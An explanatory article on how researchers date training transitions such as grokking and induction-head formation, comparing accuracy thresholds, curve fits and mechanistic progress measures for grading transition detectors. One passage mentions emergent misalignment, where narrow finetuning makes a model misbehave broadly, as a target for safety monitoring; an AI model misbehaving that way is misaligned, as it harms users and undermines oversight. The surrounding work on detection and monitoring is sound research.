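# What counts as ground truth for a neural network training transition

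## What is a training transition, and why does its date need a reference?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, and training adjusts them until the function does some task well. Most of this adjustment is gradual, but sometimes a network changes fairly quickly from one way of working to another. It may gain a new ability, or start to reach the same answers by a different internal route. Such a change is called a training transition. Researchers have built detectors, which are procedures that use the records of a training run to estimate when a transition happens. Grading a detector requires the true time of the transition, which isn't given in those records. Someone therefore has to choose a rule that picks out one moment, called the reference date, and treat it as the true time.

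Even an abrupt transition can be hard to date. Induction heads are components of language models that find an earlier occurrence of the current words in a text and copy what came next. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), these heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (word pieces) of training in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022. The models' use of long contexts improved sharply in the same window. This is a textbook abrupt transition, but the window is about as long as all the training before it.

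### Steps, losses and checkpoints

At each training step, the computer runs some examples through the network, measures how wrong the outputs are (the loss), and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that loss. For tasks with a fixed list of answers, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer, averaged over examples. Accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of examples on which the correct answer gets the highest score. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, imagines a network whose probability for the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test example while one wrong answer stays slightly more probable. The network's loss falls from 4.6 to 0.8, but its accuracy stays at zero.

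Researchers measure loss and accuracy on both the training examples and a test set that is not used in training. They need the test set because a network can reach a low training loss just by memorising the examples, while high test accuracy means that it generalises. They also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. Researchers can use these to measure things they didn't log during training, but only at the saved steps, so checkpoints saved every 250 steps can date an event only to within about 250 steps.

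### Grokking

The best-studied small example of a transition is grokking, in which a network generalises to unseen examples long after it has fitted the training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in missing entries in tables for operations such as division modulo 97 (arithmetic that wraps round at 97, as hours wrap round at 12). With half of the division table as training data, training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000. Test accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues deliberately made this run extreme by leaving out weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero, to show how late generalisation can begin.

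The standard setup today is less extreme, and comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The network receives two numbers between 0 and 112 and must output their sum modulo 113. Of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, 30% (about 3,830) are used for training and the rest for testing. The network is a one-layer transformer, trained with strong weight decay that shrinks every weight by 0.1% per step. Each step uses all the training pairs, so a step is the same as an epoch (one pass through the training data). Training accuracy quickly reaches 100%. Test accuracy stays low, then climbs to nearly 100% after around 10,000 of the 40,000 steps. Nanda and colleagues also worked out that the trained network adds using sines and cosines at a handful of frequencies, so the transition can be dated from the network's internal computation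 as well as from its accuracy.

The date for this setup varies from run to run, so nobody can look it up. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, repeated the experiment modulo 97 from 30 random starting points, for 25,000 steps each. Twenty-nine of the networks grokked. All 29 had fitted their training pairs by step 250, but the step at which test accuracy first reached 95% ranged from 6,500 to 21,000. Mehendale and Chopra call this step the grokking "onset", as several other papers do, but "95% crossing" describes it better because the rise is nearly over by then.

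### Onset, midpoint and completion

Take any quantity that moves from an old level to a new one during training. Its onset is the step at which it first leaves the old level, its midpoint the step at which it is half-way to the new one, and its completion the step at which it has settled there. An invented accuracy curve shows how far apart these can lie:

A(t) = t³ / (t³ + 10,000³)

Here t is the training step, and accuracy rises from 0 to 1. Suppose "leaving" the old level means reaching 5% and "settling" means reaching 95%. The onset then falls at about step 3,750, the midpoint at step 10,000 and the completion at about step 26,700. If settling means 99% instead, the completion moves to about step 46,300. Zhao warns that in real grokking runs, too, changing the threshold from 95% to 99% can change the reported delay.

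Real curves behave like this too. Mehendale and Chopra tracked the effective rank of one weight matrix, which is roughly the number of directions the matrix uses. This rank drops when a network groks. On average, the drop began 1,888 steps before the 95% crossing and was steepest 905 steps after it. From the same measurements, an analyst could therefore date the transition before or after the crossing, depending on whether they mark the start of the drop or its steepest point.

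A date therefore depends on the landmark, the quantity measured, such as accuracy, loss or rank, and the scale used for that quantity. If test loss falls from 4 to 0.01, the half-way point is about 2 on a linear scale but 0.2 on a logarithmic scale, so the logarithmic scale gives a later date.

A date also needs a time scale if it depends on a slope or the length of an interval. The scale doesn't affect a plain threshold, since the first step at 50% accuracy is the same on any axis. The invented curve above is steepest at step 10,000 on a logarithmic axis and at about step 7,900 on a linear one. In Power and colleagues' division run, test accuracy rises between about step 100,000 and step 1,000,000. The middle of that interval is step 550,000 on a linear scale and about step 316,000 on a logarithmic one. The logarithmic plot also makes the rise look like a late jump, though it takes up about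 nine-tenths of the run. Zhao measures the grokking delay as the time to generalise divided by the time to fit, a ratio that suits a logarithmic scale.

Defining the "new level" relative to a run's own maximum score can give a wrong date. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, at first dated an ability by the step at which a run reached half of its maximum. In one family of public models, a single outlier late in training raised the maximum and made the date wrong without any visible error. Howe then switched to fixed thresholds everywhere, which an outlier cannot move in this way but which have to be chosen by hand.

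### What detectors are for, and how researchers grade them

The case for detectors is mostly about safety. Barez and colleagues argue that if a small amount of extra training can give a model a new ability, tests of an intermediate checkpoint offer limited assurance about the finished model. With a working detector, developers would know when to test again or stop training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a detector meant for emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely.

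A hit is an alarm before the reference date, and a miss is a run that has the transition but gets no alarm. A false alarm is an alarm on a negative control, which is a run without the transition. The lead time is the reference date minus the step of the alarm. Howe insists on reporting lead time next to any measure of ranking skill. For example, across 30 small language models, two signals predicted the order in which the runs would acquire an ability equally well, each with a rank correlation of 0.977. But one gave a median of 975 steps' notice, while the other gave only 50 and was in effect detecting the change as it happened.

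*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) graded a grokking detector this way. The detector fits a simple linear model to short stretches of the network's output record and fires when the fit is ten times worse than usual for two stretches in a row. The reference date was the first step at 99% test accuracy. The detector caught four of the five runs that grokked, with a median lead of 1,068 steps, but also fired on six of the twelve controls that did not grok. A more sensitive setting caught all five but fired on eleven controls, while a stricter one fired on three controls but caught only two grokking runs. The AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen grokking run scores higher than a randomly chosen control, was 0.93. A reader who saw only that figure would not expect false alarms on half the controls.

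All of these numbers except the count of alarms depend on the reference date. Moving the date 1,000 steps earlier shortens every lead time by 1,000 steps and turns any hit with less lead than that into a late alarm. Such a shift is plausible. In Mehendale and Chopra's runs, test accuracy already averaged 16% about 3,000 steps before it crossed 95%, so an alarm 1,000 steps before the crossing would have come when the rise was well under way. Wang and colleagues' networks grok sooner and their accuracy may climb faster, but moving the reference date would change their lead times in the same way.

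False alarms also depend on the reference, because it determines which runs count as controls. Mehendale and Chopra used one of their 30 networks as a control because it had not reached 95% after 25,000 steps. It might have grokked with more steps, in which case an alarm would have been an early warning. Howe separates such runs from those in which the ability cannot form at all. The detector in *Trait-space Monitoring* raised five false positives, all in runs that later crossed the danger threshold. In runs with both an alarm and a crossing, the median lead time was zero steps.

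The same problem arises in medicine. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), which is about alarms for failures in language models, cites an evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital system that predicts sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.87 over all its predictions, 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, on those made before clinicians had begun to test or treat for it. The scores differ only because the evaluation used different cut-off times for the same model's predictions.

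### Why "phase transition" does not supply a date

Papers on training often call these changes phase transitions, but borrowing the term from physics does not settle their date, because physicists also have to start by choosing a quantity. In physics, a phase transition is a change from one behaviour of matter to another, as when water boils. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) explains that the quantity that jumps is called the order parameter, and that each transition has its own. For boiling water, density can serve as the order parameter.

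In physics, a transition can be perfectly sharp only if the system contains some infinity, a rule that Kadanoff (2010) calls the "extended singularity theorem" in *Theories of Matter*. A material's properties follow from its free energy, which physicists calculate by summing over all the arrangements its particles can take. Each term in the sum varies smoothly with temperature, so the total is also smooth for a finite system. As Kadanoff explains in *Relating Theories via Renormalization* (2011), the abrupt break that marks a transition, usually an infinity in some derivative, can therefore appear only when the system is infinitely large. A litre of water holds more than 10²⁵ molecules, so many that no thermometer could detect the difference between its transitions and perfectly sharp ones.

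A single training run is far from such a limit. It has one network of fixed size, a few thousand training pairs in the modular addition case, and curves that take hundreds or thousands of steps to rise. Researchers can train a series of larger and larger networks and check whether the change sharpens, but that is evidence about the series, and each run still has a gradual curve. There is also no agreed order parameter. Zhao's candidates include effective rank and the strength of the features that carry out the algorithm, and these may not change together. Even a perfectly sharp physical transition would be of limited help in dating a training transition, because physics locates it at a temperature or a pressure rather than a time.

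Barez and colleagues use "phase transition" loosely, for any qualitative shift, and do not assume that behaviour and internal structure change abruptly or at the same time. Nanda and colleagues describe grokking as a gradual process in which the network slowly strengthens a general mechanism and later removes the memorised one. Neither usage specifies the transition's date, so researchers have to get it from somewhere else.

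Researchers use three kinds of criteria to date a transition. A behavioural criterion uses the network's outputs, such as when accuracy crosses 95%. A mechanistic criterion uses internal structure, such as the growth of the circuit that performs the addition. An analytic criterion uses a mathematical solution of the training dynamics, so it works only for networks simple enough to have one.

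## How is a transition dated from what the model does?

Researchers date a transition from behaviour by testing the network at intervals during training and applying a rule to the resulting curve. In grokking papers the rule is usually a threshold, so the date is the first training step at which test accuracy reaches some high value. That value differs from paper to paper.

### Thresholds on test accuracy

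Mehendale and Chopra set the threshold at 95% and Wang and colleagues at 99%, and both call the crossing the "onset" of grokking. Xu's *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) requires at least 98% at three evaluations in a row. Song and Ye's *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) compares the first epoch at 99% training accuracy with the first at 98% test accuracy. Truong's *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) says that studies of a grokking network's internal structure typically use 90%. All of these thresholds are crossed well after a true onset. A 90% or 95% crossing marks late progress, and a 98% or 99% crossing is close to completion.

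A smooth invented curve shows how many steps this can amount to. Suppose that test accuracy follows a logistic function with its midpoint at step 10,000 and a scale of 500 steps:

A(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − 10,000)/500))

Solving for the step at which accuracy reaches a level p gives

t = 10,000 + 500 × ln(p / (1 − p))

If a detector fires at step 9,000, when accuracy is about 12%, its lead time depends on the threshold that defines the reference date.

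| Threshold | Used by | Step of crossing | Lead of an alarm at step 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | a possible onset rule | 8,530 | 470 steps late |
| 50% | a possible midpoint rule | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | the typical study in Truong | 11,100 | 2,100 |
| 95% | Mehendale and Chopra | 11,470 | 2,470 |
| 98% | Xu; Song and Ye | 11,950 | 2,950 |
| 99% | Wang and colleagues | 12,300 | 3,300 |

The same alarm is 470 steps late or 3,300 steps early, depending only on the threshold. Real curves can be about as steep as the invented one. Going by the averages Mehendale and Chopra report for their 29 grokking transformers, the 50% crossing came about 1,060 steps before the 95% crossing, compared with 1,470 steps on the invented curve.

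Moving the reference date cannot change which of two detectors fires first in a run, but lead times are hard to compare between papers that use different thresholds to set that date.

A low threshold would be closer to a true onset, but it is less reliable. Three of the 29 transformers passed 10% test accuracy at step 500 because of an early fluctuation, thousands of steps before their real rise. Mehendale and Chopra also trained six networks with weaker weight decay, and none of them grokked within 25,000 steps. Two still finished at 10.7% and 13.2%, so a 10% rule would assign an onset to networks that never completed the transition. An analyst can avoid both problems by starting where accuracy crosses the high threshold and searching backwards for the last step at which it was still low. This only works after the run has finished, so it can supply a reference date but can't raise an alarm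 during training.

A high threshold can also determine whether a run counts as having a transition at all. Song and Ye define grokking by a delay, the epoch of the test crossing minus the epoch of the training crossing, with negative values set to zero. A delay of zero means no grokking. They lowered the test threshold to 98% to avoid counting networks whose test accuracy stayed above 98% for many epochs before it caught up with training accuracy. If a network reaches 99% training accuracy and 98% test accuracy at epoch 100, but 99% test accuracy only at epoch 400, its delay under their rule is zero. A 99% threshold for both curves would give a delay of 300 epochs and count the run as grokking.

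Wang and colleagues also sort their runs by date. Their networks crossed 99% accuracy at step 3,398 on average with weight decay set to 1, and at step 1,528 with it set to 2. They classed the faster runs as early generalisation and excluded them when scoring their detector. They placed the cutoff in the gap between the two groups after seeing the dates. The gap is wide enough that the cutoff is not controversial here, but a different accuracy threshold would shift the dates of both groups, and if the runs were less clearly separated, it could move some of them across the cutoff.

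### Crossings that do not last, and gaps between checkpoints

The step at which accuracy first crosses a threshold is a poor date for a transition if accuracy falls straight back. Xu trained small transformers on only 50 strings of parentheses to give the nesting depth at each position. At the highest learning rate, which makes each update large, test accuracy swung so much that it crossed 98% between 80 and 87 times per run. In one run it first reached 98% at step 900 but did not hold that level for three evaluations until step 11,900. Dating the transition by the first crossing would have made this network appear to grok 13 times faster than it did.

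That run also shows how a sensible rule can create lead time. Xu's detector, which measures how much the result of two training updates depends on their order, fired at step 900, the same step at which accuracy first reached 98%. The reported lead is 11,000 steps, but it would be zero under a first-crossing rule. The longer lead is the fairer figure if the detector is meant to predict when the network becomes dependable, and zero is fairer if it is meant to predict when the network can first do the task.

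A sustained rule must also specify the spacing of the evaluations and whether the date is the first or the last of the three. Three evaluations in a row span 200 steps if they are 100 steps apart and 1,000 steps if they are 500 apart. On a smooth curve these choices move the date by a few hundred steps at most, and Xu reports that accuracy on modular arithmetic rises cleanly and then stays up at every learning rate tested. The sustained rule therefore matters most on unstable runs.

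Checkpoint spacing also makes dates late. A researcher who dates a transition to the first logged step above the threshold can never be early, and will be late by about half the logging interval on average. Mehendale and Chopra trained three simple networks with one hidden layer and then repeated the runs with finer logging, which allows a direct check. The average 95% accuracy crossing fell at step 12,833 when they logged every 500 steps, and at step 12,483 when they logged every 50. For a variant that groks much sooner, the dates were steps 2,000 and 1,667, so the coarse log put the transition 20% too late. If a detector uses a finer log than the accuracy measurement does, this delay adds to the detector's apparent lead.

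### Fitting a curve

A threshold date uses only the few measurements around the crossing. Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, use the whole curve instead. They fit the same S-shaped function to the training accuracy and to the test accuracy:

A(t) = a × erf(s × (t − t*)) + b

Here erf is the error function, which rises from −1 to 1 and is steepest at zero. The constants a and b set the height of the curve. If accuracy goes from c to d, then a is (d − c)/2 and b is (c + d)/2. (The paper's general formula makes a twice as large, but the values in its experiments match the ones here.) That leaves two unknowns to fit for each curve. The jump time t* is the step at which accuracy is halfway up, and the sharpness s is larger when the rise takes fewer steps. The steepest slope of the curve is 2as/√π.

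Miller and colleagues use these numbers to calculate a relative grokking gap, which is the test jump time divided by the training jump time, minus one. They also calculate a relative sharpness, which is the test value of s divided by the training value. The method is less sensitive to noise than a single crossing, because one stray measurement has little influence on the fit. A poor fit is also a sign that the curve doesn't have the assumed shape.

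They tried it on a linear model and on small networks that learn parity, meaning whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. They added random, irrelevant bits to the input to make the parity networks generalise later. In both settings, test accuracy rose less sharply when the relative gap was longer. The choice of threshold can therefore matter most when dating the runs that grok latest, because a slower rise puts more steps between the 5% and 95% crossings.

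The method depends on both curves having the same symmetric S shape, an assumption that fails in several common cases. In one, training accuracy jumps almost at once. The transformers that Mehendale and Chopra trained had memorised their data by the first checkpoint, so their logs contain no rise to fit. Such an early jump also makes the relative gap very uncertain. If test accuracy jumped at step 10,000, the gap would be 99 with a training jump at step 100 and 49 with one at step 200. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the framework needs extending to immediate training jumps, although the half-way threshold lets them fit their parity networks. The method would also fail on the swings in the parentheses task, because a single S-shaped curve can't describe 80 crossings.

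Even a good fit is more reliable for the midpoint than for the ends. An error function with the same midpoint as the logistic curve above, and the same slope there, matches it closely around step 10,000. But the error function reaches 99% at about step 11,860, and the logistic at about step 12,300. If an analyst fits the middle of the curve and uses the formula to date completion, the choice of formula can therefore change that date by about 440 steps.

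### Chance level and margins

The constants a and b also correct for chance. On modular addition with 97 possible answers, a network that guesses is right about 1% of the time, so halfway from chance to perfect accuracy is close to 50%. On parity, a guess is right half the time, so halfway is 75%. A 50% threshold is therefore a reasonable midpoint for modular addition, but a network would meet it on parity before training began. Similarly, 95% accuracy is 95% of the way from chance to perfect on modular addition and 90% of the way on parity.

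Accuracy records only whether the top-scoring answer is correct, so Mehendale and Chopra also measured the margin, which is the correct answer's score minus the highest wrong answer's score. In their one-hidden-layer networks, average test accuracy rose from 37% at step 10,000 to 67% at step 11,000, passing its midpoint between those steps. The median margin rose from 0.105 at step 12,500 to 0.470 at step 20,000 and ended at 0.611. It was therefore halfway to its final value at least 1,500 steps after the accuracy midpoint. Both measures describe the outputs of the same networks, so even a date based only on behaviour depends on which aspect of behaviour the analyst measures.

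Loss also reflects the margins, but it has no natural ceiling or floor to use as a landmark. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 97 answers has a cross-entropy of ln 97, or about 4.6, and a confidently wrong network has a higher loss. Test loss can therefore rise while a network memorises and fall only later, as it did in the one-hidden-layer networks, where the loss was the mean squared error. An analyst who dates the onset by the first departure from the starting loss would then be dating memorisation. Cross-entropy can also keep falling long after accuracy is perfect, because the network can always become more confident, so the completion date depends on when training stops.

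### Can the choice of metric create the jump?

A stronger objection to accuracy is that it can make a gradual change look sudden. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that some abilities seem to appear abruptly as language models get larger because of the metric the researcher chose. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues replotted results with continuous scores such as cross-entropy and found mostly smooth curves, though they allowed that some real jumps could exist.

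The effect is easy to reproduce with exact matching, where an answer counts only if every token is right. Suppose a model's chance of getting each token right rises linearly from 0 to 1 over 10,000 training steps, and that errors on different tokens are independent. The chance of getting a ten-token answer right is then the per-token chance raised to the tenth power, which reaches 5% at about step 7,410, 50% at about step 9,330 and 95% at about step 9,950. The exact-match score stays near zero for most of training and then rises sharply, even though the per-token score rises at a constant rate and passes 50% at step 5,000.

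The reference dates Xu gets from the 98% threshold correspond to very different levels of skill on two tasks. On the parentheses task, the threshold applies to single positions. Xu also trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of up to 13 actions, and applied the threshold to whole sequences. If errors are independent, a network can get 98% of the longest sequences right only if it gets each action right about 99.8% of the time.

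Modular addition has a one-token answer, so errors do not compound in this way. But each example still flips from wrong to right once the correct answer scores higher than every other answer. Accuracy jumps if the test examples all flip together and climbs gradually if they flip at different times. A sharp accuracy curve is therefore evidence that the examples flipped at about the same time. It is weaker evidence that the network's scores changed abruptly. In the linear model that Miller and colleagues used, for example, accuracy jumps while the loss decays smoothly.

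Several later papers argue that some transitions still appear when the metric is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) is the most relevant to dating because it follows checkpoints within training runs. It reports results on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions using accuracy, the probability of the correct answer, and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth. All three improved only once the loss on the training text had fallen below a certain value. This is good evidence that the cut-off in accuracy did not produce the whole effect. But the threshold is a value of the loss, so dating the transition requires converting it into a training step. When the loss is falling slowly, a small uncertainty in that value becomes a large uncertainty in the step.

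*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) replaces exact matching with the highest loss on any one token of the answer, which changes continuously. When addition models that differed only in their random starting point had to add longer numbers, their scores on this measure still fell into separate clusters. This is evidence of a real difference between models that have learnt the task and those that have not, but it comes from finished runs, so it does not show how quickly any model changed. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that jumps remain on some arithmetic and translation tasks after the metric changes. It also criticises the test that Schaeffer and colleagues used to decide which metrics show a jump, because four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not count as a jump under its cut-off.

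The two sides disagree more about whether the jumps are real than about when they happen. None of the replies shows that a continuous score and accuracy change at the same step. In the ten-token example, their midpoints can be thousands of steps apart even though both describe the same learning. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* looks for simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures of a model's output, including word length and vocabulary, which is a stricter test than a jump in one score. It can still make sense to date the transition by the harsher metric, exact match. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that a metric's meaning matters as well as its mathematical form. A user who needs the whole answer gains little from nine correct tokens out of ten, so the exact-match date is the relevant one for that user.

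### When the new level does not last

A completion date assumes that the curve has settled, but nobody can confirm that it stays settled after the run ends. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) repeated two standard grokking experiments and trained for much longer than usual. One trained a small network to classify handwritten digits, using 1,000 training images, and the other trained a transformer on modular addition. In both, test accuracy rose as expected and later fell again, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this fall "anti-grokking".

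In the digit network, test accuracy began to rise rapidly after about 100,000 steps, peaked at about 1,000,000 and had collapsed by 10,000,000. The abstract describes the collapse as a return to chance, but the plotted curve for this network falls to about 50%, and chance with ten digits is 10%, so the network lost much but not all of its ability to generalise. The collapse differs from "ungrokking", which Varma and colleagues described in 2023. In ungrokking, a network stops generalising after further training on a smaller dataset, whereas here the training data did not change.

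The large collapse in the digit network occurred without weight decay. An earlier version of the work, *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), reports that with weight decay, test accuracy dipped slightly from its peak and then levelled off. The standard modular addition setup uses strong weight decay, and its runs usually stop after tens of thousands of steps, so late collapse may rarely affect dates from those experiments. Still, the collapse shows that a transition can be called complete only over a particular stretch of training. A log can establish that test accuracy stayed above 95% from step 12,000 to step 40,000, but saying that the transition was complete at step 12,000 also assumes that nothing happens later.

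Anti-grokking also affects which runs count as examples of grokking. Mehendale and Chopra count a run as grokked if its final test accuracy is at least 95%. By that rule, a network that generalises and then collapses would count as grokked if training stopped at the peak, but not if it stopped after the collapse. An analyst who used the collapsed run as a negative control would record a false alarm when a detector correctly picked up the earlier rise in accuracy. Recording the first crossing of the threshold and any later loss of accuracy as separate events avoids this error.

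### The case for and against behaviour as the reference

A behavioural date is attractive mainly because other people can check it. Anyone with the test set and the checkpoints can recompute the accuracy, apply a different threshold and see how far the date moves. This takes little compute and requires no theory of how the network works, so the same rule can date transitions in transformers, in simpler networks and on tasks whose mechanism nobody has worked out. Behaviour is also what users and safety testers care about, whatever happened inside the model beforehand.

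The main objection is that behaviour can lag behind internal change. Xu notes that when a network has perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy, we can't tell from accuracy alone whether it is about to grok or will never generalise. If Nanda and colleagues are right that the general mechanism strengthens gradually before test accuracy rises, a detector that responds to the mechanism will fire before the behavioural date. Part of its "lead" would then be the time the mechanism takes to affect the network's answers.

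The behavioural date can also be too early for a researcher who wants to describe the finished mechanism. Truong found that the embedding, the matrix that turns each input number into a list of values, kept compressing for tens of thousands of steps after the network had generalised. In simple networks on modular arithmetic, the embedding's effective rank at the accuracy crossing was still three to five times its eventual value.

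## How is a transition dated from the mechanism inside?

To date a transition from its mechanism, researchers first work out how the trained network computes its answers. They then turn part of that explanation into a number they can calculate at every checkpoint, and look for the step at which it changes. Such a number is called a progress measure if it changes gradually as the mechanism forms, often before behaviour does. In the standard example, Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered the one-layer transformer that learns to add modulo 113.

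### How the network adds by rotation

In this network, each number corresponds to a rotation. At frequency k, the number a corresponds to a turn through the angle w × a, where w = 2πk/113. Turning through w 113 times makes exactly k full circles, so the angles wrap round just as the numbers do. Adding two numbers then amounts to making one turn after the other. The computation has four steps:

1. The embedding matrix converts the inputs a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb.
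2. The middle layers multiply these together to get the sine and cosine of the combined angle, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching identity for the sine.
3. For each possible answer c, the output matrices turn the combined angle back by wc, which gives cos(w(a + b − c)).
4. The network adds up these cosines for several frequencies, and the total is the score for answer c.

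Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only at the right answer, but at a single frequency some wrong answers score almost as high. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998. At k = 35 the same answer gets −0.990, so its two cosines sum to about 0.008, compared with 2 for the right answer.

Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves, to find the frequencies in the network's weights. Of the 56 distinct frequencies modulo 113, only six had much weight in the embedding matrix. The later layers made substantial use of five, the key frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of their five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores.

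Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network relies on these waves, since a good fit does not prove that it does. They used ablation, which means deleting part of a computation and measuring the effect. Deleting any one key frequency from the scores raised the loss significantly, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. When they deleted everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, which suggests that the rest was noise. Deleting the ten directions in the network's neurons that feed the output (a sine and a cosine for each key frequency) raised the loss to 5.27, worse than an even guess among the 113 answers (4.73). Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, passed the same tests with three or four key frequencies each.

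### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues compute their two main progress measures by repeating these ablations at every checkpoint. They run all 12,769 input pairs through the saved network and record a score for each possible answer. Each answer's scores form a 113 × 113 grid, which a two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites as a sum of waves in a and b. Each key frequency accounts for four of these waves (a sine or cosine in a times a sine or cosine in b), so five key frequencies account for twenty.

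- **Restricted loss** is the loss after setting every wave to zero except those twenty and a constant. It is low when the circuit could solve the task on its own.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs after removing the key frequencies and keeping everything else. It is low when the network can still answer the training pairs without the circuit.

Excluded loss relies on Nanda and colleagues' assumption that memorised answers are spread thinly over many waves, so that deleting a few waves hurts the general mechanism much more than it hurts memorisation.

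These curves divide the main run into three phases. The table also includes sparsity, which measures how concentrated the weights are on a few frequencies.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high | nearly flat |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high | rises slowly |
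| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly | rises sharply |

The boundary at epoch 1,400 is where excluded loss stops falling and begins to rise. Until then the network relies on memorised answers to the training pairs, so deleting the key frequencies has little effect on its loss. Afterwards the same deletion raises the loss more and more, although the ordinary training loss hardly changes. At epoch 9,400 excluded loss levels off, test loss begins to fall sharply, and the weights start to shrink faster. Test loss is a behavioural measure, so this boundary is only partly mechanistic. By epoch 14,000 the curves have settled. Nanda and colleagues give no numerical rule for any of the boundaries, so another analyst could place them somewhat differently on the same curves.

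A mechanistic onset for this run would therefore fall at about epoch 1,400. The completion date is less clear, because excluded loss stops changing at about epoch 9,400 while restricted loss keeps falling during cleanup. The onset is a weak reference date because memorisation was over by about epoch 1,400 in all five networks, while the later boundaries varied from run to run. A detector that always fired at epoch 1,400 would match the onset almost perfectly in every run, so a good score against this date would be weak evidence that a detector works unless the runs also differed in their settings.

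### Reading the circuit backwards

Nanda and colleagues read the key frequencies for both measures off the final weights and then looked for them in earlier checkpoints. They could not have fixed the frequencies before training, because these differ from run to run. One of the other four networks used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Even an observer who knew at epoch 1,400 of the main run that the network would settle on five frequencies would have had about 3.8 million possible sets to choose from. Barez and colleagues describe this backward procedure as typical of progress measures. They add that nearly all demonstrations of internal changes leading to changes in behaviour are retrospective.

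Hindsight is acceptable in a reference date, as it is when searching an accuracy curve backwards. An analyst can use it to trace where the final circuit came from and when the network began to depend on it, but not to identify the circuit while it is forming. Nanda and colleagues say they have no way to predict when the transition will happen.

Choosing the key frequencies in hindsight can also bias the date. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied simpler two-layer networks and found that the frequencies within each neuron compete during training. The winner is typically one that was large at random initialization, with input and output weights nearly in phase. If something similar happens in transformers, the eventual key frequencies are ahead of the others before any circuit exists, so a curve that tracks only the winners may start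 to move too early. One way to check is to calculate the same curve for the losing frequencies and date the onset from when the two curves separate.

In a footnote, Nanda and colleagues describe a measure that needs less hindsight. It is the largest excluded loss among the 56 frequencies, with each frequency's loss calculated separately, and they report that the resulting plots look broadly similar. An analyst could calculate this during training without knowing which frequencies the network will end up using, but would still need to know that networks of this kind add using waves. Researchers learned that by reverse-engineering trained networks.

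The footnote's version also helps with negative controls. A run that never groks has no final circuit to supply key frequencies, so the usual restricted loss has no clear meaning for it. Nanda and colleagues trained one such network without weight decay, and its "full" excluded loss did not rise, as it should not in a control, though this result comes from one run.

### When does a circuit exist?

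One could say a circuit exists when its parts are present, when they are connected, or when the network's output depends on them. These can happen at different times, as they did for the induction circuit in a small language model. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues trained this model, which has two layers and about 3 million weights, on ordinary text for *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024).

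Attention heads move information between positions in a text, and the circuit needs two kinds. A previous-token head in the first layer marks each token with the one before it. An induction head in the second layer uses those marks to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared, such as "ley" after "Durs".

Hoogland and colleagues followed the circuit with four scores. The last two are based on work by Olsson and colleagues (2022).

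- **Composition** is calculated from the weights alone. It measures how strongly a second-layer head reads from the directions that a first-layer head writes to.
- **Previous-token matching** is the attention a head gives to the token just before the current one, averaged over random sequences.
- **Prefix matching** also uses random sequences, but with one token repeated. It measures the attention a head sends back from the second occurrence to the first.
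- **The in-context learning score** is the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th. It becomes more negative as the model gets more help from earlier text.

| Change | Steps |
|---|---|
| The heads begin to compose | 900–6,500 |
| Previous-token matching rises | 6,500–17,000 |
| Prefix matching rises | 8,500–17,000 |
| In-context learning improves | 8,500–17,000 |

Here the connections between the two kinds of head began to form before either kind showed its mature attention pattern. An analyst who dates the circuit from these connections could put the onset as early as step 900, while one who waits for prefix matching would put it after step 8,500.

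Each of these dates is only a window, and the score could have begun to rise at any point inside it. The window's edges come from plateaus in a separate measure, the local learning coefficient, which estimates how freely the weights can change without raising the loss. The dates also rely on hindsight, because Hoogland and colleagues picked out the heads by what they "eventually become".

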